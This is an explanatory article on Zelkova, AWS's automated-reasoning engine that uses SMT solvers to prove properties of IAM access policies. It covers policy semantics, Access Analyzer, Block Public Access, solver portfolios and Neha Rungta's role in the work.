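# Neha Rungta and Zelkova: proving properties of AWS access policies, and the case for checking AI outputs the same way

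## Access policies, SMT solvers and Rungta's part in Zelkova

Zelkova is a software engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that proves facts about who can reach data and machines in the cloud. It takes an access policy, which is a list of statements that allow or deny access to a resource, translates it into a logical formula, and runs programs called SMT solvers on the formula. This is a form of automated reasoning, the use of software to prove or disprove statements about a system by mathematical logic. Most AWS customers never see Zelkova, because it works inside other AWS security services. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, helped to build Zelkova and later argued in public that the same kind of reasoning can check what AI systems write and do. Whether Zelkova's record supports that argument depends on what Zelkova proves and what it needs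 before it can prove anything.

### The allow and deny rule

A company that keeps its files on AWS controls who may read or change them by writing access policies. AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) stores and enforces these policies. For each request, AWS gathers facts such as who is asking, what action they want to take, on which resource and from which network address. It then compares these facts, called the request context, with the policies that apply.

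According to AWS's documentation, every request fails by default except those from the account's root user, who has full access. Any other request succeeds only if some allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The order of the statements makes no difference. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes explicit denies, which a deny statement causes, from implicit denies, which happen when no statement matches.

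People nevertheless misread policies, even small ones. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, the 2020 paper on a service called IAM Access Analyzer, give an example with three statements. It looks at only two facts about a request, the private network it comes from and the organisation behind it. With the names simplified, the policy reads:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
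- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

Applying the rule to a few requests gives these results:

| Request | Allow: network A or B | Allow: organisation 2 | Deny: network B unless organisation 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, organisation 3 | matches | no match | no match | granted |
| Network B, organisation 1 | matches | no match | no match | granted |
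| Network B, organisation 2 | matches | matches | matches | refused |
| Another network, organisation 2 | no match | matches | no match | granted |
| Another network, organisation 1 | no match | no match | no match | refused |

A request from organisation 2 on network B matches both allow statements and is still denied. The deny statement exempts organisation 1, but that exemption doesn't grant access, so organisation 1 gets in only from networks A and B. A reviewer therefore can't verify the policy by checking each line on its own. In the Access Analyzer paper, Backes and colleagues write that policy verification "is not compositional", because the effect of an allow statement depends on every deny statement that might overlap with it. Real policies are also much longer than this three-statement example. The 165 policies on which they tested their method had a median length of 91 lines,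 and the longest had 810.

A single statement can make a policy wrong. AWS describes an administrator who wants to keep one account out of a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service. The administrator writes a statement that allows everyone except that account. AWS denies access by default, so the bucket was already closed to outsiders, and the new statement opens it to nearly everyone, including anonymous visitors. The administrator needed a statement that denies access to that one account.

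### Why searching and testing fall short

Some AWS customers wrote scripts that look for suspicious patterns, especially the wildcard `*` in the field that names who gets access. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, the 2018 paper that introduced Zelkova, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues show how this fails with two policies for a message queue. Both use `*` to let anyone send messages to the queue if the message comes from one named source, but they state that condition with different operators. The first uses the plain operator, which requires a request to name the right source, so only that source can write to the queue. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues`, which checks the source only if the request names one, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

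A script that flags every wildcard raises a false alarm about the safe queue. If it is changed to ignore wildcards that come with a condition, it misses the open queue. Either version would probably miss the bucket that admits everyone but one account, because the formula AWS gives for that policy contains no wildcard.

Testing has a different weakness: there are too many possible requests to try. AWS's IAM Policy Simulator shows only whether a given request would succeed. According to the Access Analyzer paper, there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme. Trying every address at a billion a second would take roughly 10²² years, before combining them with accounts, actions and resources. In practice, people test the requests they think of and usually miss the dangerous one.

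### What an SMT solver decides

Reasoning about all requests together avoids this problem. In *A billion SMT queries a day*, an edited keynote lecture, Rungta (2022) starts with the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether any assignment of true or false values to a set of variables meets all the given constraints. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends the problem to variables that stand for numbers, strings of text and other kinds of data. An SMT solver is a program that tries to solve such problems. Its two definite answers are SAT, which here means that some assignment makes the formula true, and UNSAT, which means that none does.

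A small case in arithmetic shows both. Take the formula

x + y ≤ x − y

and ask whether any whole numbers satisfy it. They do: with x = 5 and y = −1 the left side is 4 and the right side is 6. The answer is SAT, and the solver can supply those numbers as its evidence. Now add a second constraint:

y > 0 and x + y ≤ x − y

Subtracting x from both sides of the inequality leaves y ≤ −y, so 2y ≤ 0 and y cannot be positive. The two constraints therefore contradict each other for every x, and the answer is UNSAT. A few steps of algebra rule out infinitely many pairs of numbers without testing any of them.

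A solver also proves claims this way, by searching for an exception. Suppose the claim is that x + y is greater than x − y whenever y is positive. The solver receives the opposite of the claim, which is the second formula above. UNSAT means that no exception exists, so the claim holds for every x and y. SAT would have meant that the solver had found a counterexample. AWS uses the same arithmetic to explain Zelkova and adds an example with text. Joining string b to the end of string a makes a longer string than a unless b is empty. A solver finds this exception, which people easily forget.

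For an access policy, the variables are the fields of the request context, and Zelkova builds a formula that is true of exactly those requests the policy allows. For the earlier policy with two networks, Zelkova can check whether any request from network B on behalf of organisation 2 is allowed. The deny statement rules out all such requests, so the answer is UNSAT, which covers every user name, network address and hour of the day. If the question is whether organisation 2 can get in at all, the answer is SAT, with a request from some other network as the example. Rungta calls an UNSAT result a universal statement, one that holds over all possibilities and not only those that somebody has tested or imagined. Testing can show that a bucket is open, but it can show that the bucket is closed only if it covers every possible request.

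### Soundness, specifications and "provable security"

An analysis is sound if, given a correct model of the system, it never declares that a property holds when it does not. The wildcard script is unsound because it can pass an open queue. Hughes and Bultan had earlier turned policies in another language, XACML, into satisfiability problems, but their analysis checked only up to a fixed bound. In the Zelkova paper, Backes and colleagues call that analysis unsound because a violation may lie beyond the bound. Zelkova's encoding has no such bound. Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it cannot handle or if the solvers run out of time.

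Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The Access Analyzer paper defines a summary of a policy as sound if it covers every access the policy allows, and gives "everybody has access" as a sound summary of any policy. A useful analysis must also avoid false alarms.

Zelkova proves a theorem about a formula, and the theorem applies to the real bucket only if the formula means the same thing as the policy does when IAM enforces it. People at AWS wrote the translation from policy to formula, and they have to keep it correct as AWS adds features. AWS writes that other techniques "guess and check, but Zelkova knows", which is fair as a contrast with pattern matching but is true of the real bucket only if the translation is correct.

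Zelkova's users must also decide what to prove. A specification is a statement of what a system should do, precise enough to check the system against. "Nobody outside the university's private network can download files from the computer science department's buckets" is nearly precise enough, and an engineer can write it in a form that Zelkova accepts. "The bucket should be secure" is too vague. Rungta said in the 2022 keynote that the answer is correct, but that its correctness "depends on asking the right question." For example, a proof that students cannot read the exam answers doesn't show whether strangers can. The Access Analyzer team had found that customers struggled to work out which properties mattered to them, write them down formally and interpret the result. The team took this as a reason to have the machine list who has access and let a person judge the list.

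AWS markets the whole effort as "provable security". In *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a June 2019 post on All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, applies the term to tools that prove the absence of unintended configurations that could expose data. AWS's *Provable security* offers "higher assurance", while in the abstract of Rungta's talk *Provable Security at AWS* (2019) the phrase is "absolute assurance". The more modest wording fits the method better. In a later post about its authorization engine, AWS writes of proving that systems adhere to *specific* security properties. A proof that a policy grants no public access is very useful, but it does not help when a thief logs in with an employee's password, because the policy is meant to allow requests made with that employee's login.

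### Rungta's career and the Zelkova team

Rungta came to this work from software verification. According to Amazon Science's *For Neha Rungta, it's the journey that matters*, she joined an automated reasoning lab as an undergraduate at Brigham Young University in Utah, knowing nothing about the subject. A visit to NASA's Ames Research Center to present the lab's work persuaded her to go to graduate school. She earned her doctorate in computer science at Brigham Young in 2009, with a thesis on finding errors in concurrent software, where several processes run at once and some faults may appear only under rare timings. At NASA Ames she worked on airspace modelling, automated program analysis and symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs to cover many possible runs at once. AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) dates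 her work at AWS from 2016, but SiliconANGLE's *Automated reasoning versus machine learning* (2020) puts her departure from NASA in 2017. By 2019 she was a principal engineer in AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, and by 2022 she was director of applied science for AWS Identity, which is responsible for access control. MENA TECH's *From reactive to proactive*, a roundtable from AWS's conference in late 2025, still lists her under that title.

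Zelkova was the work of a team, not Rungta's invention alone. She is one of nine authors on the 2018 paper and one of eighteen on the Access Analyzer paper. Both lists are alphabetical, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. She also co-wrote *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020), which has more than a dozen authors and covers the control that stops customers from opening storage buckets to the public. According to *Neha Rungta*, a short conference biography from TU Wien, she launched both Access Analyzer and that control, which has more to do with bringing services to customers than with inventing the underlying engine. She gave the 2022 keynote and was the sole author of the accompanying invited paper, about running Zelkova at a billion solver queries a day.

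Zelkova dates from the early days of the Automated Reasoning Group, which AWS launched in 2016. At the group's first demonstration day, Sean McLaughlin presented Tiros, a tool that answers questions about a customer's network. Zelkova came from an offshoot of that work, according to Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*. By the time of the 2018 paper, AWS was already using Zelkova many millions of times a day. The S3 web console used it to label buckets as public or not public, and AWS Config, which audits customers' settings, ran it again whenever someone changed a policy. AWS's own security team scanned the company's internal accounts with it and automatically opened a ticket for each violation. The threat-detection service GuardDuty instead used it to check that a new customer's policy granted the permissions GuardDuty needed to operate.

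In these early uses, Zelkova mostly reported on policies. S3 Block Public Access, which was using Zelkova by June 2019, went further and rejected any new bucket policy that would allow public access. IAM Access Analyzer followed on 2 December 2019 and listed the outsiders with access to a customer's resources. AWS later added checks that developers can run on a policy before deploying it, as Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes. One check compares an edited policy with the old version and determines whether the edit grants anyone new access.

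## How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula, and a formula into findings

Zelkova can reason about every possible request because the allow and deny rule translates almost word for word into logic. The formula for a whole policy is:

(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

Each part, such as allow₁, is a smaller formula that is true of exactly the requests that one statement matches. In the Zelkova paper, Backes and colleagues build these formulas from the variables p for the principal (the user, account or service that makes the request), a for the action and r for the resource. A statement may list several principals, and a request needs to match only one, so the formula joins them with "or". Actions and resources work the same way. The request has to match all three lists and meet every condition in the statement.

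Conditions need one more kind of variable, because a request may lack the fact that a condition refers to. For each such fact, Zelkova adds a true-or-false variable that records whether the request includes it. This variable separates the safe message queue described earlier from the open one. With the plain operator, the condition becomes:

source exists and source = the named source

With the prefix `ForAllValues`, it becomes:

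if source exists, then source = the named source

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a request that leaves out the source meets this second condition.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is to decide whether one policy is no more permissive than another. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with the files of a university course, stored under the name cs240. Policy X reads:

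- Allow students to read the exam.
- Allow teaching assistants to read the exam and the answers.

Policy Y reads:

- Allow everyone to read every cs240 file.
- Deny students the answers.

Both policies concern only the action of reading a file, so the formulas can leave the action out:

X: (p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf) or (p = tas and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y: (r starts with cs240/) and not (p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)

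X is no more permissive than Y if Y allows every request that X allows. As in the arithmetic example, the solver looks for an exception, here a request that satisfies "X and not Y". X mentions only cs240 files, which Y's allow statement covers. Y could refuse the request only through its deny statement, which applies to students who ask for the answers. X lets students read only the exam, so no request satisfies the formula. The solver returns UNSAT, which means that X is no more permissive than Y.

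The reverse check, "Y and not X", gives SAT. For example, Y allows a student to read cs240/Class-Roster.pdf, and X does not. A worse example is a stranger reading the exam answers in cs240/Answer.pdf. Y's deny statement works as written, but it applies only to students, so the answers are still public.

Running the check in both directions gives one of four results:

| "X and not Y" | "Y and not X" | Result |
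|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | UNSAT | X and Y are equivalent |
| UNSAT | SAT | X is less permissive |
| SAT | UNSAT | X is more permissive |
| SAT | SAT | neither policy contains the other |

The 2018 version of Zelkova returned only the result. Backes and colleagues left it to future work to show the user an offending request, such as the one for the class roster.

Comparison also lets people write a requirement as a policy, in a language they already use. For the earlier rule about the university's private network, an administrator writes a policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. This policy is an upper limit. If a bucket's policy is no more permissive, nobody outside the network can read the files. Policy Y fails this check. A policy can also serve as a lower limit, as in GuardDuty's check on new customers.

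AWS gave customers a direct way to compare policies in November 2023, according to its *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, an existing policy lets users start and stop only the virtual machines tagged with their own names. A developer writes a new version that omits the tag condition. The check returns FAIL because the new version would let users stop each other's machines.

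### Wildcards, address ranges and hard problems

Zelkova writes the policy's `cs240/*` as "starts with cs240/" in the formula for Y. In AWS policies, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. If a pattern has at most two `*` wildcards and no `?`, Zelkova translates it into conditions on how a string starts, how it ends and what it contains. For example, `cs2*/*Exam` becomes "starts with cs2, contains / and ends with Exam".

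When Zelkova translates a wildcard pattern into conditions on how a string starts and ends, it has to prevent the two parts from overlapping. The string "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it does not match `ab*bc`, which needs two separate b's. Zelkova therefore adds the constraint that the string is not "abc". Patterns with more wildcards can also require text to appear in a certain order. The pattern `a*b*c*d` requires a b before a c, but checking only that the string contains both letters between the a and the d would also admit "acbd". For such patterns Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns that can specify order.

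Ranges of network addresses become arithmetic on bits. An address in the older IPv4 scheme has 32 bits, and the range 11.22.33.0/24 contains all addresses that share its first 24. Zelkova sets the last eight bits of the request's address to zero with a bit mask and compares the result:

(address AND 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0

One equation covers 256 addresses. A solver can also prove that this range lies within the wider range 11.22.0.0/16, so a policy limited to the narrow range is no more permissive than one limited to the wide range. Counting addresses is harder. Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other things, it allows more than a set number of addresses. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of writing that test in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

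Wildcards make the whole problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody knows such a method, and finding one would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. That question was still open in late November 2026, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026).

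To find a string that matches some patterns and avoids others, a program can build the string one character at a time and record how far it has got in each pattern. Each record takes little memory, but with 20 patterns of ten positions each, there may be 10²⁰ different records to work through. Solvers can fail on much smaller cases. Backes and colleagues report that two widely used solvers could not decide whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because any string that matches the longer pattern has all the b's the shorter one needs.

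PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and few real policies come near it. In a random sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. For the rest, AWS runs several solvers at once and sets time limits.

### Asking who has access

Policy comparison requires someone to write the limit, and for most customers this was a bigger obstacle than the solver's speed. Rungta describes a security engineer who works hard on a specification and gets back only a yes or no, which doesn't show whether the specification itself was right. AWS supplied ready-made checks for common concerns such as public access, but it could not guess every company's rules.

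In the Access Analyzer paper, Backes and colleagues replace the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The machine produces a list of findings, plain statements of who can reach a resource, which a person then accepts or rejects. Rungta considers this change one of the main reasons all AWS customers could use Zelkova, including those who don't know logic.

The earlier policy with two networks shows how the machine arrives at its findings. The policy allows networks A and B, allows organisation 2, and denies network B to everyone except organisation 1. It names two networks and two organisations, and it treats all other networks alike and all other organisations alike. Three network values and three organisation values are therefore enough to represent every request:

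| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | refused | refused |
| **Any other network** | refused | allowed | refused |

Computer scientists call this kind of grouping predicate abstraction. It reduces an astronomical number of requests to nine combinations, of which the policy allows five. A list of those five would be accurate but clumsy, since the whole top row amounts to "network A". Access Analyzer's method gives three findings instead:

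- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organisation 2 have access.
- Requests from organisation 1 on network B have access.

These findings cover six combinations, but the policy refuses one of them, organisation 2 on network B. An exact finding would be "organisation 2, except from network B", but the AWS team chose to avoid exceptions because they make findings harder to judge. The findings are still sound, so anyone who accepts all three can accept the policy. They do cause an occasional false alarm, as when a reviewer worries about organisation 2 on network B and then finds that the policy already keeps it out.

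Backes and colleagues nevertheless call the findings precise, in the weaker sense that each one includes at least one allowed request that no narrower finding would cover. Narrower findings can use only values that the policy names, so there can be no finding for "organisation 2 from any other network", and the broad finding about organisation 2 has to stay.

This definition also leads to a search that does not fill in the whole table. The team calls the method stratified predicate abstraction, because it works down from broad findings to narrow ones:

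1. The search starts with "everyone has access". The narrower findings are network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. A request that fits none of them comes from some other network and some other organisation, and the policy refuses it. The search therefore drops "everyone has access" and tries the four narrower findings.
2. Network A passes the test, because it admits organisations that the policy does not name. Organisation 2 passes because it gets in from networks that the policy does not name. Network B and organisation 1 both fail: unnamed organisations cannot use network B, and organisation 1 cannot get in from unnamed networks.
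3. The search narrows the two failures further. The only combination that the accepted findings do not already cover is organisation 1 on network B. The policy allows it, so it becomes the last finding.

The search takes six Zelkova queries, while the full table takes nine. The difference grows quickly with the number of fields, because once the search has accepted network A, it doesn't need to split that network's requests by organisation. A policy that names ten values in each of five fields has 11⁵ (161,051) combinations.

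Backes and colleagues prove that the search always ends with findings that together cover everything the policy allows, none of which is redundant. They also tested it on real policies, starting with 1,387 chosen at random and excluding the easy ones, which had fewer than ten possible findings. That left the 165 mentioned earlier. For the median policy, the number of questions was 22% of the number of possible findings, though for 15% of policies the search had to try them all. For 64% of policies, the final list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. All but one of the policies took less than 430 milliseconds per finding. The results are good for speed and brevity, but the experiment did not measure whether people judge the findings correctly.

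### The zone of trust

For most companies, a full list of who has access would mostly be their own staff. Access Analyzer leaves them out by using a "zone of trust". According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the customer chooses either one AWS account or an organisation, which is a group of accounts under common management. Access Analyzer then treats everyone inside as trusted and reports only access from outside. If a company chooses its whole organisation, a bucket that one department shares with a supplier's account produces a finding, but a bucket shared only with another department does not. Rungta says the idea took a couple of years to find, though it looks obvious.

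The customer archives a finding if the access is intended and edits the policy if it is not. Access Analyzer rechecks a policy whenever somebody changes it, although an update may take up to 30 minutes, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. If Access Analyzer can't fully determine whether a statement lets an outsider in, it reports a finding anyway. It also doesn't look inside the outsider's account, so it may report access that nobody there can currently use. Both choices favour false alarms over missed access. A customer can still miss external access in any AWS region, or group of data centres, where they haven't turned the service on.

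The service also cannot determine whether access is appropriate. Customers no longer have to write a specification in advance, but they still have to know what access they want to allow. Suppose a finding shows that an outside account can read a bucket of payroll files. The account may belong to the company's current payroll contractor or to one whose contract ended last year, and the policy looks the same in both cases. If an administrator archives the finding by mistake, the files stay exposed, even though the proof behind the finding is correct.

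### Several policies at once

The original Zelkova analyses individual policies, while a real request often depends on several. One policy may belong to the bucket, another to the person making the request, and a company can set further limits for all its accounts. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, a paper that Rungta co-wrote, show that separate answers about each policy do not simply add up. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read from a bucket called Photo in account 222. (A role is an identity that a person or program can take on.)

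| Case | Ace's own policy allows Ace | Photo's policy allows Ace by name | Photo's policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | refused |
| B | yes | no | no | refused |
| C | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Zelkova can check whether each of the two policies allows Ace, but those two answers are not enough to determine AWS's decision. Cases B and C give the same pair of answers, yes and no, and AWS decides them differently. The answers leave out delegation. In case C, the bucket's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator passes the access on to Ace.

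Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that checks Photo's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. For a role like Ace, it treats a request as allowed if Ace's own policy allows it, Photo's policy allows it in at least one of the two checks, and no policy explicitly denies it. Zelkova still supplies the formula for each policy. A small purpose-built language describes how to combine the formulas, and engineers can compare that description line by line with the code of AWS's authorization engine.

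To check that the model matches the real engine, the team generated about 1,500 test cases and ran each one through the model, the engine and a program based on AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time. The documentation was incomplete in two unusual cases, and AWS changed it. The tests covered how whole policies can interact, but assumed that Zelkova interprets each single policy correctly. They are strong evidence that the model matches the engine, but they don't prove it, and the proofs about access depend on that match.

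By 2025, other Amazon teams were using Zelkova to find everyone who could reach sensitive data, such as payment and health records, and to test changes to company-wide limits before applying them. Zelkova answered 99% of a million sampled requests within 349 milliseconds. In June 2025, AWS began offering customers a similar analysis as a feature of Access Analyzer (AWS 2025). The feature lists which of a company's own users and roles can reach a chosen resource. It evaluates all the relevant policies together, which fills part of the gap that the zone of trust leaves, but it does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

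An analysis can correctly report who may do what and still miss a danger that arises when permitted actions form a chain. In *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026) study buildings whose locks, lamps and sensors exchange messages through AWS. If a lamp may send messages to a sensor, and the sensor may send messages to a lock, then somebody who takes over the lamp may be able to influence the lock, even though no policy lets the lamp contact it. The researchers use an SMT solver to find which devices can send messages to which others, then search the resulting network for such chains. They also describe a lamp whose policy lets it listen only to the channel that carries its own name. The lamp chooses that name when it connects, so if it calls itself `#`, which the messaging system reads as a wildcard,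 it can also listen to the other lamps' channels.

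## Running solvers a billion times a day

By 2022, AWS was making a billion SMT queries a day to analyse access policies, up from about a thousand a day five years earlier. The billion is the number of calls to solvers, not of customers or policies, and one policy can need many calls. Even the small policy with two networks and two organisations takes six queries before Access Analyzer can list its findings.

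Much of the growth came from AWS packaging the engine in Access Analyzer, which a customer turns on with one click. It then analyses every new or edited policy, and periodically rechecks all policies in case it missed a change. Engineers usually run a verification tool only until they have proved something, then move on. In 2018, before Access Analyzer existed, Backes and colleagues reported between a few million and tens of millions of Zelkova runs a day.

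Later figures cover more than Zelkova. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* (2023) reports that AWS makes more than a billion solver calls a day, but this includes work on code and hardware. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion a day for one solver, cvc5, across several products. The latest figure, from Amazon Science in 2026, is "billions of queries daily" for all the Automated Reasoning Group's production services.

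### A billion requests a second

The billion solver runs a day are separate from the billion runs a second that AWS gives for its authorization engine, which grants or refuses each live request. The engine's job is easier because it compares one actual request with the policies that apply, so it doesn't need a solver to search through all possible requests.

AWS has used formal verification on this engine too. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025), which Rungta co-wrote, describes how a team spent four years building a replacement that behaves the same way as the old Java engine. The team found it easier to write a new engine than to prove the existing code correct, and chose Dafny, a language designed for writing programs together with proofs about them. It then compiled the Dafny code into Java that engineers could read and debug.

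A proof that the new code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches the old engine, so the team compared the specification's behaviour with the real system's throughout the project. By the end, they had used 10¹⁵ production samples, equal to about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one.

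### Several solvers in parallel

Zelkova sends each query to several solvers at once and uses whichever answer arrives first. Computer scientists call this a portfolio solver. It helps because solvers use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide where to search next, and a formula that one solver gets stuck on may be easy for another.

The 2018 portfolio had three members: Z3 and CVC4, which are general-purpose solvers, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for text patterns. Backes and colleagues took a million checks that ended in UNSAT and a million that ended in SAT, and recorded which solver finished first:

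| Fastest solver | UNSAT checks | SAT checks |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

Z3Automata is more useful than it looks, because it often solved problems that Z3 and CVC4 would never have finished. It turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks how much of the pattern a string has matched so far. This method always reaches an answer eventually, whereas Z3 and CVC4 are built for a more general class of text problems and can run forever on some patterns.

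It wins only when the answer is SAT, because of the kind of formula Zelkova produces. In the team's experience, an UNSAT result always came from a contradiction among the simple text constraints, which Z3 and CVC4 find quickly. To answer SAT, a solver must find a request that meets every constraint, including the complicated ones.

Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formula. That is a good result, but at ten million questions a day, 100,000 would still take longer.

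### Block Public Access and the meaning of "public"

A slow answer matters most where AWS acts on it immediately. When a customer tries to attach or change a policy on a storage bucket, they wait while S3 Block Public Access uses Zelkova to check whether the policy grants public access. If it does, the control rejects the policy.

AWS first had to define "public". According to D'Antoni and colleagues, the definition had to match customers' intuitions and be precise enough to use in proofs. It also had to work without further information from the customer, so that turning on the control would take one click. AWS therefore reads the trusted parties from the policy itself. A policy normally names a few accounts, networks or users, and AWS treats it as public if it lets in anyone else. Bouchet and colleagues call the property of admitting only trusted parties "trust safety".

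To check whether a bucket is public, Zelkova removes the parts of the policy that admit only trusted parties and uses a solver to determine whether the rest allows any request. The bucket is public if the solver returns SAT and not public if it returns UNSAT.

Network addresses don't fit this scheme well. A company may own millions of them, so a policy that names a large range can still be private. But a policy could also name hundreds of large ranges that together cover the whole internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, addresses, the size of a "/8" range, which contains every IPv4 address with the same first number. A policy that relies on addresses to limit access is public if it admits more addresses than this limit.

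Solvers are not designed to count solutions, and trying 16 million addresses one by one would take too long. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid this by grouping addresses that the policy treats alike. A simplified version of their example has three statements:

- Allow a user named Alice from addresses that begin with 14 or 15.
- Allow a user named Bob from addresses that begin with 20 or 21.
- Deny all requests from addresses that begin with 14.

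The names do not make these users trusted parties, because AWS assigns account numbers but not usernames. The addresses therefore have to keep the public out. They fall into three groups, and the solver needs to test only one address from each:

| Addresses beginning with | Size of group | Does the policy allow any request? | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | no | 0 |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | yes, from Alice | 16,777,216 |
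| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | yes, from Bob | 33,554,432 |

The total is 50,331,648, three times the limit, so the policy is public.

One of Zelkova's newer solvers, NFA2SAT, cannot do this addition. For its benefit, the team works out beforehand which groups would exceed the limit together. Here the last group is enough by itself, and so are the first two combined. The question then becomes a formula without arithmetic:

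(allowed from 14.0.0.0 and allowed from 15.0.0.0) or allowed from 20.0.0.0

The team tested both versions on 700,000 policies that mention network addresses, with the three-second limit that Block Public Access uses in production. The version with addition timed out on 13 policies and the version without it on seven.

### Why a timeout counts as "public"

When no solver finishes in time, Zelkova has no proof either way, so Block Public Access treats the bucket as public. This keeps the analysis sound, because AWS never declares a bucket not public without a proof, but it can lock out people who should have access.

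Rungta describes how a solver update could cut off access to a bucket without any action by the customer. Suppose a solver has proved a bucket "not public", and AWS then installs a new version that times out on the same query. The bucket is then labeled "public", the control restricts it, and its intended users lose access. Internet-connected devices also depend on these checks, so a timeout could keep somebody with a smart lock out of their own home.

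AWS therefore considers it unacceptable for a new solver to fail on a single query that the old solver could handle, even if the new one answers more queries overall.

### The cvc5 upgrade

AWS ran into this problem when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. It wanted to switch partly because cvc5 could supply proofs of its UNSAT answers. Before the switch, engineers ran CVC4 and cvc5 version 0.0.4 on about 15,000 Zelkova queries, with a 30-second limit on each. Cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but it timed out on others that CVC4 could solve.

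The engineers traced the new timeouts to a disabled rewrite rule. Rewrite rules replace part of a formula with a simpler equivalent. For example, a solver can shorten "starts with ab and starts with abc" to "starts with abc". Without the right rule, the solver may have to run a search that simplifying the formula would have avoided. AWS worked with cvc5's developers to restore the rule in version 0.0.7.

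The fix dealt with the timeouts, but cvc5 still took two seconds on many easier queries that took CVC4 one. Customers wait for Zelkova when they save a bucket policy, and the solvers account for most of that wait. AWS didn't want to double the wait, so it kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it.

The same question came up again with cvc5 version 1.0.0. It produced better proofs, but in early tests it was faster than previous versions on some queries and slower on others. Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor who works on the solver, told Amazon Science that a change to the code makes it do better about 80% of the time and worse the other 20%. A researcher comparing averages would call that progress, but it means AWS has to keep old versions in service and fix bugs in each of them.

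Barrett's work with AWS began at a conference in Oxford in July 2018, where he heard Byron Cook, an Amazon scientist, describe how the company was using the software Barrett had worked on for almost 20 years. Amazon gave his laboratory small grants and later larger ones, which supported the research behind cvc5. Barrett became an Amazon Scholar in 2023, and several students and postdoctoral researchers on the project have joined the company.

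By 2024, the portfolio contained CVC4, cvc5, Z3 and NFA2SAT. D'Antoni and colleagues classed about 72% of their 700,000 address policies as trivial. On the rest, using the version without addition, NFA2SAT was fastest 105,948 times, cvc5 92,412 times, CVC4 403 times and Z3 241 times. Z3 had been fastest on about 96% of the 2018 checks. The tests used different kinds of questions, so the difference doesn't show that Z3 got worse, but it does show why AWS would hesitate to choose one solver for everything.

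### Reordering the same formula

A solver's speed also depends on how the formula is written. To test this, AWS used the annual SMT competition's program for reordering the parts of a formula and renaming its variables. The meaning stays the same, so "x > 0 and y < 3" could become "b < 3 and a > 0". The engineers made five shuffled versions of each query in their benchmark and timed them along with the original.

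In the original order, cvc5 solved more of the queries than CVC4. After shuffling, cvc5's times varied much more than CVC4's, and it timed out on several queries. Part of its advantage therefore depended on the way Zelkova writes formulas, which AWS had arrived at through a lot of trial and error. So when AWS adds a feature to its policy language, the translation from policy to formula has to produce formulas that are fast to solve as well as correct.

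Rungta asked researchers for solvers whose speed stays stable between versions and when a formula changes slightly. She suggested building portfolios into the solvers themselves, spreading one search over many computers in the cloud, and developing specialised solvers for narrow classes of problem. AWS offered research grants and planned to provide benchmark queries for solver developers. Rungta acknowledged that some variation is hard to avoid because the search methods involve chance.

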